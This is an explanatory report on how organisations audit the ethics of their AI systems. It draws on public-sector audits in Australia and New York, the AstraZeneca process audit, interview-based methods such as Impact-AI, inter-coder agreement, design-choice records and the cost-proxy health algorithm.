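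The ATO set up a body of this kind, the Data Ethics Review Panel, in November 2021 for ethical problems that staff could not resolve themselves. By April 2024 the panel had never met. It meets only when needed, so this proves little on its own. However, staff would be most likely to notice such problems during the data ethics assessments that the ATO has required since January 2022 for new or significantly changed projects. In August 2024, 32 of the 43 AI models in use (74%) had no completed assessment.

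The 74% figure overstates how often staff broke the rule, since 19 of the models were older and, in the ATO's view, had not changed significantly. Even so, more than half of the other 24 models (14) had no assessment. The ATO's ethics team kept a register of assessments but did not check whether projects had completed them as required. Few problems were therefore likely to reach the panel, and nobody can say whether it would have handled them well.

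The transport department in Queensland, Australia, uses image recognition to detect drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the programme has an oversight board that meets regularly and records its main decisions. But the department has not assessed whether the board and the arrangements around it fully address the ethical risks. The department also had no policies, risk management process or oversight for QChat, a government chatbot with 3,020 active users in the department.

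Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reported that New York State's comptroller audited the state's agencies for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transportation. Only the motor vehicles department had a policy requiring review, and it had no specific procedures to enforce the policy, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). Without such procedures, staff could not easily follow the policy, and an auditor could hardly check whether they complied.

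### How the AstraZeneca audit worked

These were audits of public bodies, whose auditors publish their findings. Mökander and Floridi's study of AstraZeneca is valuable because outsiders rarely see an ethics audit inside a company. At the time, AstraZeneca employed over 76,000 people in business areas that operated independently. Besides the document that divided its principles into commitments, it had created an online playbook for developing and testing AI, an internal consultancy to advise staff, and a board to review high-risk uses.

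A large outside professional services firm, whose name is confidential, conducted the audit in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the results were for internal decision-makers. The auditors reviewed governance across the company to assess whether structures and processes were sound and complete. They also reviewed selected projects in depth to see whether the teams that built or used AI followed those processes. They relied on interviews with decision-makers and samples of documents, and did not test any model or examine source code or datasets in detail. The audit therefore assessed whether controls existed and whether people followed them, but provided much less evidence about whether the controls worked.

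Process audits may cost less than technical ones, but they are still expensive. The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of about three and a half people working full time. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, attribute those hours to AstraZeneca's employees, so the auditors' own time and fee come on top. About four other full-time staff had been putting the company's AI governance into practice during 2020 and 2021. The audit of the ATO cost the Australian National Audit Office about 893,000 Australian dollars and had a team of ten.

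During their 12 months with the company, Mökander and Floridi read working documents and joined weekly meetings, including those in which the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once, and took notes instead of recording. Because they found new interviewees through earlier ones, they may have missed employees outside those circles.

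AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the University of Oxford administered the money. Mökander explains in his thesis that the agreement providing this funding also gave him access to the company. Three of the five people who wrote the companion article on corporate AI governance were AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the programme it describes. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce findings the company wants to hear. They say they agreed clear boundaries with the company and checked what employees told them against other sources.

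The funding matters more for some findings than for others. The researchers report that parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document at the time of the audit, a year after the board published the principles. AstraZeneca had little reason to want that in print, so the finding is fairly credible. The researchers' view that businesses have clear incentives to pay for such audits deserves more caution. Part of their evidence is that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design, but a bug is not an ethical problem, and the study did not measure what the audit saved.

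The study also covers only one company, AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi consider it highly representative of large firms that have adopted AI principles. Yet Mökander and colleagues argue that drug companies are unusually well placed to govern AI, because they have long handled sensitive data and worked under close regulation. If so, companies in less regulated industries will probably find it harder to govern AI. The study describes how the audit worked but doesn't include the auditors' verdict on any of the five principles, so readers can't tell how well AstraZeneca did.

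### Deciding which systems count as AI

Auditing a company's AI requires first deciding which of its systems are AI, and AstraZeneca's employees disagreed about this. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, explaining that the team only did large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The companion article mentions "countless meetings" on the subject and describes a three-way trade-off between how precise a definition is, how easily people can apply it and how widely it applies.

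AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and instead listed examples in its playbook. The company's AI governance covers an automated test that helps assign patients to arms of a clinical trial, because the result affects people, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. The company rates each covered system as low, medium or high risk, depending on the dangers to people and to the company and on how much the system decides without human judgement.

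Managers can work with such a list, but it does not produce an inventory of the company's systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to choose which projects to review in depth. This is a serious weakness, and the researchers mention it only briefly. A team that doesn't think it uses AI won't put its system forward, however risky it is, and a team that knows it uses AI may prefer to show its tidiest work.

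Later audits confirm how hard it is to make that list. In September 2024 the ATO told its auditors that it had disclosed every use of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. In January 2025 it told the auditors that it had retired the original models, but that its staff now used commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large amounts of data. Queensland's transport department had no central record of its AI systems either.

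The Australian National Audit Office was less tolerant of this gap than Mökander and Floridi were. It wanted a central inventory that could include each system's purpose, cost, risks, performance and role in decisions. A list of examples may be enough for a company to start governing its AI, but it is a poor basis for an audit, because a sample from an incomplete list can't support a conclusion about the whole organisation.

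### What each department means by risk

AstraZeneca's auditors also found that departments understood risk differently. Many people in research and development worked directly with patients or their data, and typically thought of harm to patients. Sales and marketing staff usually thought of financial or contractual risk. One interviewee said that some colleagues who had worked in data protection for years immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics".

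Mökander and Floridi regard the patient-centred and the financial views as equally valid. They recommend one procedure across the company for compliance assurance, which compares practice with laws and regulations. They would adapt the procedure to each department for risk assurance, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how people identify and manage risk. The companion article expresses more doubt about common compliance standards, because laws differ between countries and industries.

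Adapting the questions to each department makes them easier to answer, but an auditor who adapts them too much will miss the same problems the department misses. Suppose a sales team uses AI to forecast demand and worries only about its contracts. If the auditor asks only about contracts, nobody considers the clinic that runs out of a drug because the forecast was wrong. If every department had to consider a short list of possible harms to people, the auditor could still adapt the other questions without letting a department exclude those harms.

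Staff at Queensland's transport department also used the kinds of assessment they already knew, as the data protection specialists at AstraZeneca had. Before the state introduced its AI policy in September 2024, the department assessed its traffic cameras mainly through privacy impact assessments and its chatbot through an information security assessment. These covered some ethical issues, including discrimination and accountability in the case of the cameras. But the Queensland Audit Office found that neither system had had a full ethical risk assessment, so the department did not know whether it had identified all the risks.

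### Systems that come from outside

The auditors asked teams how they had collected, cleaned and processed their data, because AstraZeneca had committed to "robust, inclusive datasets". Teams that had trained their own systems could answer. For one system that involved an external partner, neither the team nor the auditors could see the data. An employee said, "We don't have access to that data," and that attempts to get it had failed.

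Mökander and Floridi conclude that a company should apply the same requirements to every system it uses, wherever the system comes from. Otherwise, managers could avoid scrutiny by handing risky projects to outside partners. They suggest adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures rather than creating new ones. An auditor could then examine a purchase like any other management decision, asking whether the buyer requested information about the training data, what the supplier answered and who approved the purchase.

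Queensland's cameras show that a buyer can check a good deal without seeing any training data. An outside supplier owns and runs the system, but its contract includes performance targets for accuracy. The department carries out weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments, and meets the supplier every quarter to review performance. There are also several rounds of human review, with these results for 2024:

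| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments checked by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million |
| Possible offences reviewed by the state's revenue office | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

The supplier's staff referred only about 5% of what they checked, so they do more than approve whatever the software flags. This is some evidence that human review achieves its aim. AstraZeneca's auditors examined no outputs, so they had no comparable evidence. But a buyer cannot tell from the totals whether the software wrongly flags some groups of drivers more often than others. To find out, it has to collect the figures itself or make the supplier provide them.

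### Open questions and yes-or-no answers

The auditors at AstraZeneca preferred open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, to a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Mökander and Floridi grant that checklists can help organisations identify risks and give individual employees more power to raise concerns. But checklists can also turn an audit into box-ticking. One auditor told the researchers that the richest information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

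The researchers thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's own experts debated how to measure a property of a particular model, because the debate challenged people's assumptions about what fairness or transparency meant. They concluded that metrics are mainly useful for prompting ethical discussion and informing design rather than deciding whether a system is "ethical".

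Auditing through discussion suits a company that wants advice, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether the company kept its promises. Discussions are hard to repeat, and two auditors may have very different ones about the same project. The most striking finding about the ATO came from a yes-or-no question that the auditors could answer for all 43 models, which was whether the model had a completed ethics assessment. A long conversation with one conscientious team would not have revealed that most of the other models had no completed assessment.

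Counting passes can also mislead. The 11 models that passed this check shared just two assessments. One was only a preliminary assessment, which covered ten of the models together and concluded that they did not need a full one. An auditor who only counted would record ten passes from it. Asking why nobody saw a need for a full assessment might show whether those passes mean anything.

### Why audit processes without testing models?

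Some AstraZeneca employees were surprised that the auditors showed so little interest in the technology. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI," and felt that the discussions covered only basic assumptions and whether the documents were complete.

Mökander and Floridi concede much of this objection. A process audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but it is "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects over time of systems that learn and change. Without test results, it also cannot show whether a system treats people fairly today.

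The researchers still see good reasons to audit processes. Companies guard their code and data closely, and a process audit requires less access to them. It can also lead to a better approval procedure, which can improve every system that later goes through it, whereas a test of a finished model concerns only that model. Auditors and developers can work on the procedure together, which separates accountability from blame. The researchers also argue that people can understand a technology through its design and intended purpose, even when its inner workings are opaque.

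The approaching audit prompted managers at AstraZeneca to discuss the principles with their teams, and gave business areas an incentive to develop controls they could show to the auditors. This preparation was useful, but it makes the audit's evidence harder to interpret, because a company that has spent months preparing may look better than it usually does. Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparations were taking, and one had to remind the team that the audit was not the reason for the work.

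A process audit can also show that an organisation does not know what its systems are doing. The ATO put 14 AI models into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring and reporting on their performance. They concluded that gaps in the ATO's procedures made it harder for the ATO to demonstrate that its models were fair. This finding is serious because the ATO uses some of its models to select taxpayers for compliance action. The auditors did not conclude that the models treated taxpayers unfairly, and this evidence could not have supported that conclusion.

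For these reasons, a process audit works better alongside technical tests than in place of them. Mökander and Floridi call the two approaches complementary. The Australian National Audit Office describes its governance work as a first step, which it will continue while it develops the ability to do more technical auditing.

It is uncertain how much process audits change. The AstraZeneca researchers described the difficulties of carrying out an audit but did not try to measure its effects on the company's AI systems. The ATO and the Queensland departments agreed to every recommendation their auditors addressed to them, but agreeing is easy, and the ATO had already postponed its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025. In New York City, the state comptroller criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in 2023. The comptroller later followed up, and after three years the city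 had only partially implemented the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). If the main advantage of a process audit is that it improves future systems, someone has to check later that the process has changed.

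## Interviews as audit evidence

An auditor who returns after a year can see from the files whether an organisation has rewritten its approval procedure, but usually has to ask people whether they work any differently. Interviews supplied much of the evidence in the AstraZeneca audit, and some audit methods rely on them for nearly all their evidence.

### What interviews add to documents

Interviews sometimes reveal reasons that people would not put in a project file. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people at a large private firm about an AI tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had since abandoned. There had been little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One of its leaders said the firm had built it because the business was keen "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain". The explanation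 is plausible, but this leader had joined later to deal with modelling difficulties and had taken no part in the original decision, so an auditor would want to hear it from someone who had.

Interviews can also reveal disagreements that are missing from minutes, which tend to record what a committee decided but not who objected. The quality committee of the hypothetical hospital, for example, noted the gap in follow-up calls and agreed to keep it under review. If a doctor on the committee tells the auditor that she asked for the tool to be switched off, but the chair remembers no objection, the auditor has a reason to find out what happened to her request.

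Third, documents often omit informal practice. A nurse who thinks the tool ranks some patients too low might keep a private list of them and call them when there is time. The list is not in the hospital's records, so the auditor will probably learn about it only by asking how the nurse spends a shift.

Documents are usually better evidence than interviews of what an organisation decided and when. Most have a date, and they existed before the auditor arrived, whereas people compose interview answers for the auditor. The hospital's data scientist said that the team had corrected the tool, and only the version log showed that it had not. It is therefore safer to treat an interview answer as a claim to check than as a finding.

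### How a semi-structured interview works

In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same words. The answers are easy to compare, but the interviewer cannot pursue a surprising one. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer has a subject and lets the conversation develop. A semi-structured interview combines the two, with the interviewer working from a guide of topics and main questions but free to rephrase them, reorder them and ask follow-up questions. The guide gives different interviews a common core, and the follow-ups allow the kind of open questioning that AstraZeneca's auditors preferred.

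In a typical sequence from the interview guides for the Impact-AI method, which Züger and colleagues developed, the interviewer first asks what the important design decisions were, such as which languages the system works in. The interviewer then asks how the team made those decisions and what the arguments for them were. Suppose the project's leader answers that the team began with English because most users speak it. The auditor can then ask who counted the users, whether anyone argued for another language, and where the team recorded the decision. These questions move the interview from a general explanation towards events that other people may remember or records may confirm.

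The wording of the main questions matters too. In the Impact-AI guide, the interviewer asks for an example of how the views of affected people influenced the work, which is harder to invent than a simple yes. The interviewer also asks a less neutral question, whether AI systems "inherently built on practices of extraction and exploitative working conditions" could ever be in the public interest. A leader who rejects the premise has to dispute it before answering, and one who wants a good rating can easily guess which answer the auditor would like.

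### The Impact-AI method from start to finish

Züger and colleagues at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin designed their method for projects that claim to use AI "for good", for instance to protect wildlife or improve public debate. They judge a project by its contribution to the public interest and to sustainability. They developed the method over about eight months with two campaigning organisations, Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good. They also consulted a council of eleven outside experts and tried the method on an AI project at their own institute.

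An audit begins with a conversation in which the project's owners explain how the system works and agree with the auditors on which team members to interview. The auditors then do desk research, reading the project's website, reports, research papers, news articles and social media posts. They ask the owners for non-public documents, including funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation of models and datasets. They also talk to independent experts in the project's field. A doctor, for example, might tell the auditors of a medical tool which errors are common and which are dangerous.

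The auditors use this background to tailor the interview guide. They drop questions that do not fit and add others, mostly about the particular system's harms and technical details. If the project uses a language model, for example, they ask which existing model it builds on. Most questions stay the same, and Züger and colleagues argue that this keeps audits of different projects comparable.

At least four interviews follow:

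| Interview | Who answers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI project governance | Organisational lead | Goals, roles, reasons for using AI, how the team made decisions |
| AI project sustainability | Organisational lead | Users and affected people, complaints, possible harms, working conditions, funding |
| AI system facts | Technical lead | The model and its performance, the origin and upkeep of the data |
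| AI system sustainability | Technical lead | Discrimination, privacy, security, energy use, sharing of the model and data |

Together they cover 68 topics and 218 questions, or about 54 questions per interview. A two-hour interview would leave just over two minutes for each question and its answer. Some questions are optional, but an auditor who tries to get through the whole guide will have little time for the follow-ups that make a semi-structured interview worthwhile.

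The auditors may also interview people who use the system or are affected by it. They choose these people for what they are likely to know, a practice called purposive sampling, and ask them selected questions from the four guides. Züger and colleagues require these interviews only if they are needed for the case, so an audit could consist of four conversations with two project leaders.

The auditors record and transcribe every interview, then label passages in the transcripts and documents by subject. They then rate the project on 32 criteria in six groups: governance; transparency and participation; facts about the model and data; and one each for social, environmental and economic sustainability. Each criterion is a question, which the auditors have linked to the interview questions that supply the evidence. Each rating is one of five colours, from green (good) to red (bad), so that people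 outside universities can understand the results.

Assigning the colours is harder than reading them, because the criteria don't specify how much evidence separates one colour from the next. One criterion is whether there is "convincing evidence" that the project has achieved its intended outcomes, and others depend on whether something is "sufficient" or "appropriate". In the hospital example, by contrast, the auditor had written down what each rating required. Züger and colleagues plan to describe best and worst cases to make ratings more consistent, and they hope to add experiments on models and data where they can get access.

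When they submitted their paper in January 2026, the researchers had audited two of the 15 projects they planned to audit. Züger told Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that established non-governmental organisations ran both projects, one on fighting disinformation and one on democratic opinion formation. *Impact AI*, HIIG's page about the research, lists one published assessment report, from 2026, on Full Fact AI. This software helps journalists and fact-checkers monitor the media and find claims worth checking, while people judge whether the claims are true. The report covers the project's strengths, possible improvements and recommendations.

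One report is too few to show how consistently the method works across projects. The method has also changed, from 32 criteria to the 25 that HIIG now describes. Züger and colleagues had argued that keeping the criteria fixed helped make projects comparable. If they rated the first projects on the 32 criteria, they would have to rate them again before comparing them with later ones.

### Coding an answer

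Coding an interview transcript means attaching short labels to its passages. An auditor with several long transcripts can then collect everything people said on a subject, including remarks that do not fit the emerging conclusion, rather than relying on memory of the striking parts. In the Impact-AI method, auditors take deductive codes from the assessment criteria before reading a transcript, and add inductive codes when they find something the criteria do not cover.

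Suppose the auditor at the hypothetical hospital asks a nurse what she does when the tool ranks a patient too low. She answers: "Officially I can move a patient up the list. But my manager gets a count of the changes every month, so I usually just ring the patient in my break."

One of Züger and colleagues' criteria is whether a project thinks seriously about possible harm and takes appropriate steps to prevent it. The auditor can turn this into the deductive code "harm management" and attach it to the nurse's whole answer, because moving a patient up the list is a safeguard against a bad ranking. No existing code covers the calls she makes in her break, so the auditor creates an inductive one, "unrecorded workaround", defined as any action staff take to correct the tool without leaving a record. The auditor then rereads the earlier transcripts to see whether other nurses described the same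 thing.

The new code changes how the auditor reads the hospital's documents. Suppose the log shows only three changes to the list in six months. On its own, this might suggest that the nurses find the ranking reliable, but after the interview it could equally mean that they avoid the official safeguard. The auditor cannot tell from the nurse's answer which is true, but can now ask for the monthly counts and the telephone records, and ask the manager what the counts are for.

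Coding still requires judgement. Another coder might take the nurse's first sentence as evidence that the safeguard works and stop there, or might see a call made during a break as ordinary kindness that needs no code. If an audit's conclusions depend on such choices, its readers need to know whether a second coder would make the same ones.

### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out, two people can code the same passages without consulting each other. Suppose they each read 100 passages and decide whether "harm management" applies:

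| | Second coder applies the code | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
| First coder applies the code | 40 | 10 |
| First coder does not | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 passages, or 80%, which sounds impressive. But each coder applied the code to half the passages. If they had both done so at random, they would have agreed to apply it to about 25 passages and agreed to leave it off another 25, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

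kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, so the coders achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance.

The correction matters most for rare codes. Suppose each coder applies "unrecorded workaround" to 10 of the 100 passages, but they choose the same passage only twice. They also agree on the 82 passages that neither chose, so their observed agreement is 84%, higher than before. By chance they would have agreed on 82% (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), so kappa is only about 0.11. An auditor who reported the 84% would hide that the coders mostly disagreed about where the workarounds were. The most important passages in an audit, such as an admission that someone skipped a test, are often rare.

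A high kappa, like agreement between raters, does not show that anyone is right. Coders can also agree on every code and still differ over the final rating, so it helps to measure agreement on the ratings too. For a five-colour scale, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring colours as less serious than one between green and red.

Neither Züger and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report a kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between coders. Züger and colleagues do not describe having a second person code the same transcripts. Two of Kim and colleagues separately coded three transcripts from a study with 17 interviewees and found "substantial agreement". Most of the differences were about wording, so one person coded the rest. Researchers sometimes reserve "substantial" for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, but without a figure readers can't tell whether it means that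 here. The codes were also for studying how well the prototype worked, so agreement on them is little evidence that two auditors would give a system the same rating. Other ethics auditors may calculate such figures, but these two teams had more reason than most to publish one because they want other people to use their methods.

In 2027 HIIG intends to teach the Impact-AI method to fellows from journalism, public institutions, companies and elsewhere, who will apply it to a real system. Whether people working separately would reach the same rating will then become a more practical question. According to HIIG's *Impact AI Project Council*, outside experts also discuss the project's results and interpretations. They may notice a one-sided reading, but their discussion does not measure how often separate ratings agree.

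### Early tests of a third-party prototype

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed their prototype for experts from outside the team that builds or runs a system. They use "assurance" to mean a combined process and technical audit, repeated as the system develops and intended to help the organisation improve. Elsewhere the word usually means the degree of confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its readers.

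The auditor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, those who put the system into use, end-users and members of affected communities. Each role has its own interview questions about the stages of a system's life, from the original decision to use AI to monitoring after release. A table of responsibilities shows which stages to explore most closely with each role. The six roles cover a broader range of people than the two leads at the centre of the Impact-AI method and give the auditor several accounts of the same decision.

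After the interviews, the auditor is supposed to collect data, code, models and documentation, then rate the process and the outcome separately on a four-level scale. One item, for example, covers whether a system fits into the organisation's existing work. The team gets the lowest process rating if it has not considered how people do the task today. The system gets the lowest outcome rating if it is worse than the existing way of working in every relevant respect. These descriptions are more specific than the Impact-AI colours, although the top two process levels for this item differ mainly in whether the team could have consulted more people or documents.

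The researchers tried the prototype on the abandoned tagging tool and on a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was meant to support its users' daily work, but the team had not consulted them enough at the start, and the users disliked it when they tested it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's later effects but had no way to get it.

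These discoveries are useful, and the one about the tagging tool might have saved the firm a good deal of money if someone had made it earlier. However, the first case is a weak test of the prototype, because the researchers used its interviews to help design their rating scale and then applied the scale to the same tool. The housing case is a fairer test, because they had revised the questions before they began it.

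In both cases, the researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that the method requires. They knew about outcomes only from what interviewees told them, so they tested the interview half of the prototype much more thoroughly than the other half. The lowest overall grade in their scheme is for audits with inadequate access, and an auditor with only these interviews might have to give that grade.

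The researchers also interviewed six experts in auditing, assurance or AI governance. Most considered the prototype complete and expected professionals to find it easy to learn, but they were judging it from a ten-minute presentation and had not used it. Three thought errors could arise from auditors' skills, from inconsistent judgements, or from not knowing in advance what information an audit would need. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party audit of this kind. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. This is a reason to be cautious about the researchers' conclusion that such a framework is necessary, but less so about the faults they found in the two tools.

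Some participants suggested replacing interviews with emails to save time. Emails would work well for factual questions, such as when a team last retrained a model, but badly for questions about motives or disagreements, because people can polish their answers or have a manager check them, and the auditor cannot ask about a hesitation.

### Where interview evidence can mislead

In interviews, managers often describe their own work. In the Impact-AI method, the organisational lead describes the project's management culture and power relations, and a junior employee might give a very different account. The auditor can use triangulation, which means checking one source of evidence against other kinds. If the lead says that a user's complaint changed the system, the auditor can look for the complaint in the records, check the version log and talk to the user. This works only when an event left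 a trace or had other witnesses. If two directors settled a matter over lunch, the auditor can rely only on their accounts of the conversation.

The audited organisation may also influence who is interviewed. In an Impact-AI audit, its owners help select the interviewees, and they may be tempted to leave out critics, such as an engineer who opposed the launch. An auditor can reduce this problem by picking names from a full staff list, asking every interviewee who else knows about a decision, and approaching former employees. But the organisation usually supplies the list, and former employees can refuse to talk. Choosing interviewees carefully also doesn't correct for bias in which projects are audited. HIIG's *Call for Projects*, published in October 2026, invites organisations to volunteer for assessment. Those that apply are probably more confident in their work, or more willing to learn,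 than those that do not, so even perfect interviews with them would provide little evidence about AI "for good" in general.

Hindsight distorts what people remember. After a tool fails, its designers may sincerely recall having had doubts that they never voiced, and after a success they may forget how much they guessed. Memories also fade. One end-user at the housing agency said early work on the tool "felt a little messy" in their mind, and three successive teams had developed it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend auditing from the earliest stages, while the people who made a decision are still there and remember it. For an older system, an auditor can show interviewees an email or a plan from the time and ask what they knew when they wrote it. This may help them remember, but they may also repeat what they have just read instead of recalling it, as people tend to do. Records also often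 omit the options a team rejected, so they are little help in asking about those.

Some interviewees know the answer but are afraid to give it. An engineer who says that a manager ignored a warning may lose a promotion, and the manager may lose more by admitting it. It probably helped that the tagging tool had already been abandoned when its developers criticised it. Kim and colleagues made participation voluntary, let interviewees decline questions and promised them anonymity. They also left participant codes off some sensitive quotations, so that nobody could connect several remarks to one person. These measures work less well in a small team, where colleagues can recognise an opinion without a name. Anonymity is hardly possible when a published report names the project and the main interviewees are its two leads. Anonymity also makes the evidence harder to check. If the auditor cannot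 tell the manager about the engineer's claim without exposing the engineer, the manager cannot respond to it, and readers of the report cannot judge how well placed the source was.

Finally, interviewees may not know the answers. The same end-user at the housing agency said that the questions were far from their usual way of thinking and wondered whether their answers had helped. They also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions, and the researchers interviewed none of those people. An auditor can direct questions to the people whose jobs should equip them to answer, use plainer words, and make it clear that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. That reply can itself be a finding, for instance when it comes from the person responsible for monitoring the tool. But better questions won't help if nobody in the organisation knows the answer. The people a system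 affects may not know either, because someone whom the tool ranked too low for housing may never find out that it ranked them.

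## Records of design choices as audit evidence

When the people who built a tool have left or forgotten why it works as it does, an auditor can look for what they wrote down at the time. A design-choice record states a decision about a system, who made it, why, and which alternatives they rejected. Even a project with many documents may not have one that includes all of this.

### What counts as a design choice

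A design choice is a decision about a system that could have gone another way. The hypothetical hospital's team had to choose a target, the outcome the tool predicts. Emergency readmissions and complications noted by a doctor are both plausible targets, but they would put different patients at the top of the list. The team also chose which past records the tool would learn from. Other design choices include the threshold, here a cut-off of 200 calls, and the interface, which determines whether a nurse can move a patient up the list and who hears about it. Before any of this, someone decided to use AI, although the hospital could have asked ward nurses which patients they were worried about.

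Setting a threshold means choosing which mistakes to risk, though it can look like a purely technical decision. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) compares two uses of ranking in health care. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment takes few resources, so missing a critically ill patient is much worse than assessing someone who turns out to be fine. In a care programme with few places, admitting a patient who doesn't need help takes a place from one who does. Someone has to judge how much each mistake matters, because the data can't determine it, and an auditor can ask who made that judgement.

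### Results, changes and reasons

Some records summarise a result, as a model card does for a trained model and a datasheet does for a dataset. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists nine headings for a model card, including intended use, performance measures, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. A datasheet covers why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what others may use it for.

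A version history lists changes to the code, usually with a date and a name, and a log records what happens while the system runs.

Decision records contain the reasons for design choices. They can be short notes written for the purpose, or minutes and emails that show the options and the arguments. Suppose the hospital raises its cut-off from 150 calls to 200. The version history shows that the number changed on 3 May, and the model card gives the tool's accuracy at the new setting. The auditor would need a decision record to learn whether the cut-off was raised because the hospital had hired more nurses or because a manager had wanted better figures for the annual report.

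### The documents an internal audit collects

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for companies that audit their own AI before launch. Its name, SMACTR, comes from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are the documents that each stage requires or produces.

| Stage | From the product and engineering teams | From the auditors |
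|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of ethical principles; product requirements | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing records of the system's development | Map of the people involved; findings from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Model cards and datasheets | Checklist of the documents that should exist |
| Testing | None | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
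| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks, written with the auditors | Updated risk analysis; summary report |

One of the paper's invented examples is a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, and the model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness. At the reflection stage, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on. The other example is a tool for detecting child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. That audit might end with the company cancelling the project, so the decision to use AI is also open to review.

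All these documents go into an algorithmic design history file, an idea the researchers took from makers of medical devices. An auditor should be able to use the file to reconstruct the key decisions and events in a system's development. But the framework has no separate document for rejected options, which may appear in design reviews or interview transcripts if anyone mentioned them.

When documents are missing, Raji and colleagues let auditors write them afterwards or require the team to do so. Late documents help whoever maintains the system next, but they are weaker evidence, because a datasheet written in June can describe a dataset accurately without showing what the team knew when it chose that dataset in January. An auditor who accepts late documents should at least mark them as late.

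The framework also depends on the company's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside audit with access to only part of the social network's code, lists its dead ends. The mapping and collection stages lead to similar dead ends when auditors cannot question engineers or see undisclosed settings.

### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues want records of the whole life of an automated decision process, including after launch. They base this on English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official followed a proper process, and seldom whether the result was right. For example, officials must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. A reviewer can apply the same test to an AI system by examining which factors its designers selected, without understanding the model's mathematics. A process is reviewable if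 its records allow this kind of assessment.

The framework has 12 steps in four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying whatever the organisation will not build. Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, training the model and testing it. Decision-making covers deployment, everyday use and the consequences for people, and investigation covers audits and disclosure. At each step, the organisation works out who might have to answer to whom, and keeps the records that the questioner would need. For data collection, these may include the options the team dismissed. For data preparation, they include which proxies, or measurable stand-ins, the team chose and why. Once the system is in use, the records should show what staff actually do, which often differs from the manual.

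Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything. A reviewer may not find the important page among thousands, and a large store of records about vulnerable people is itself a danger. They therefore want records to be proportionate to their purpose, relevant, accurate and comprehensible to their readers.

This advice is sensible, but following it requires someone to recognise in advance which choices matter. The researchers call it "unwitting opacity" when people leave something out because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. Working through the 12 steps makes this less likely, but a choice that everyone in an industry takes for granted can still go unrecorded.

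### A health algorithm that predicted cost

One such choice was to use the cost of care to measure need, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss as a poor measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

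The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores and inputs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with records of their later health. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

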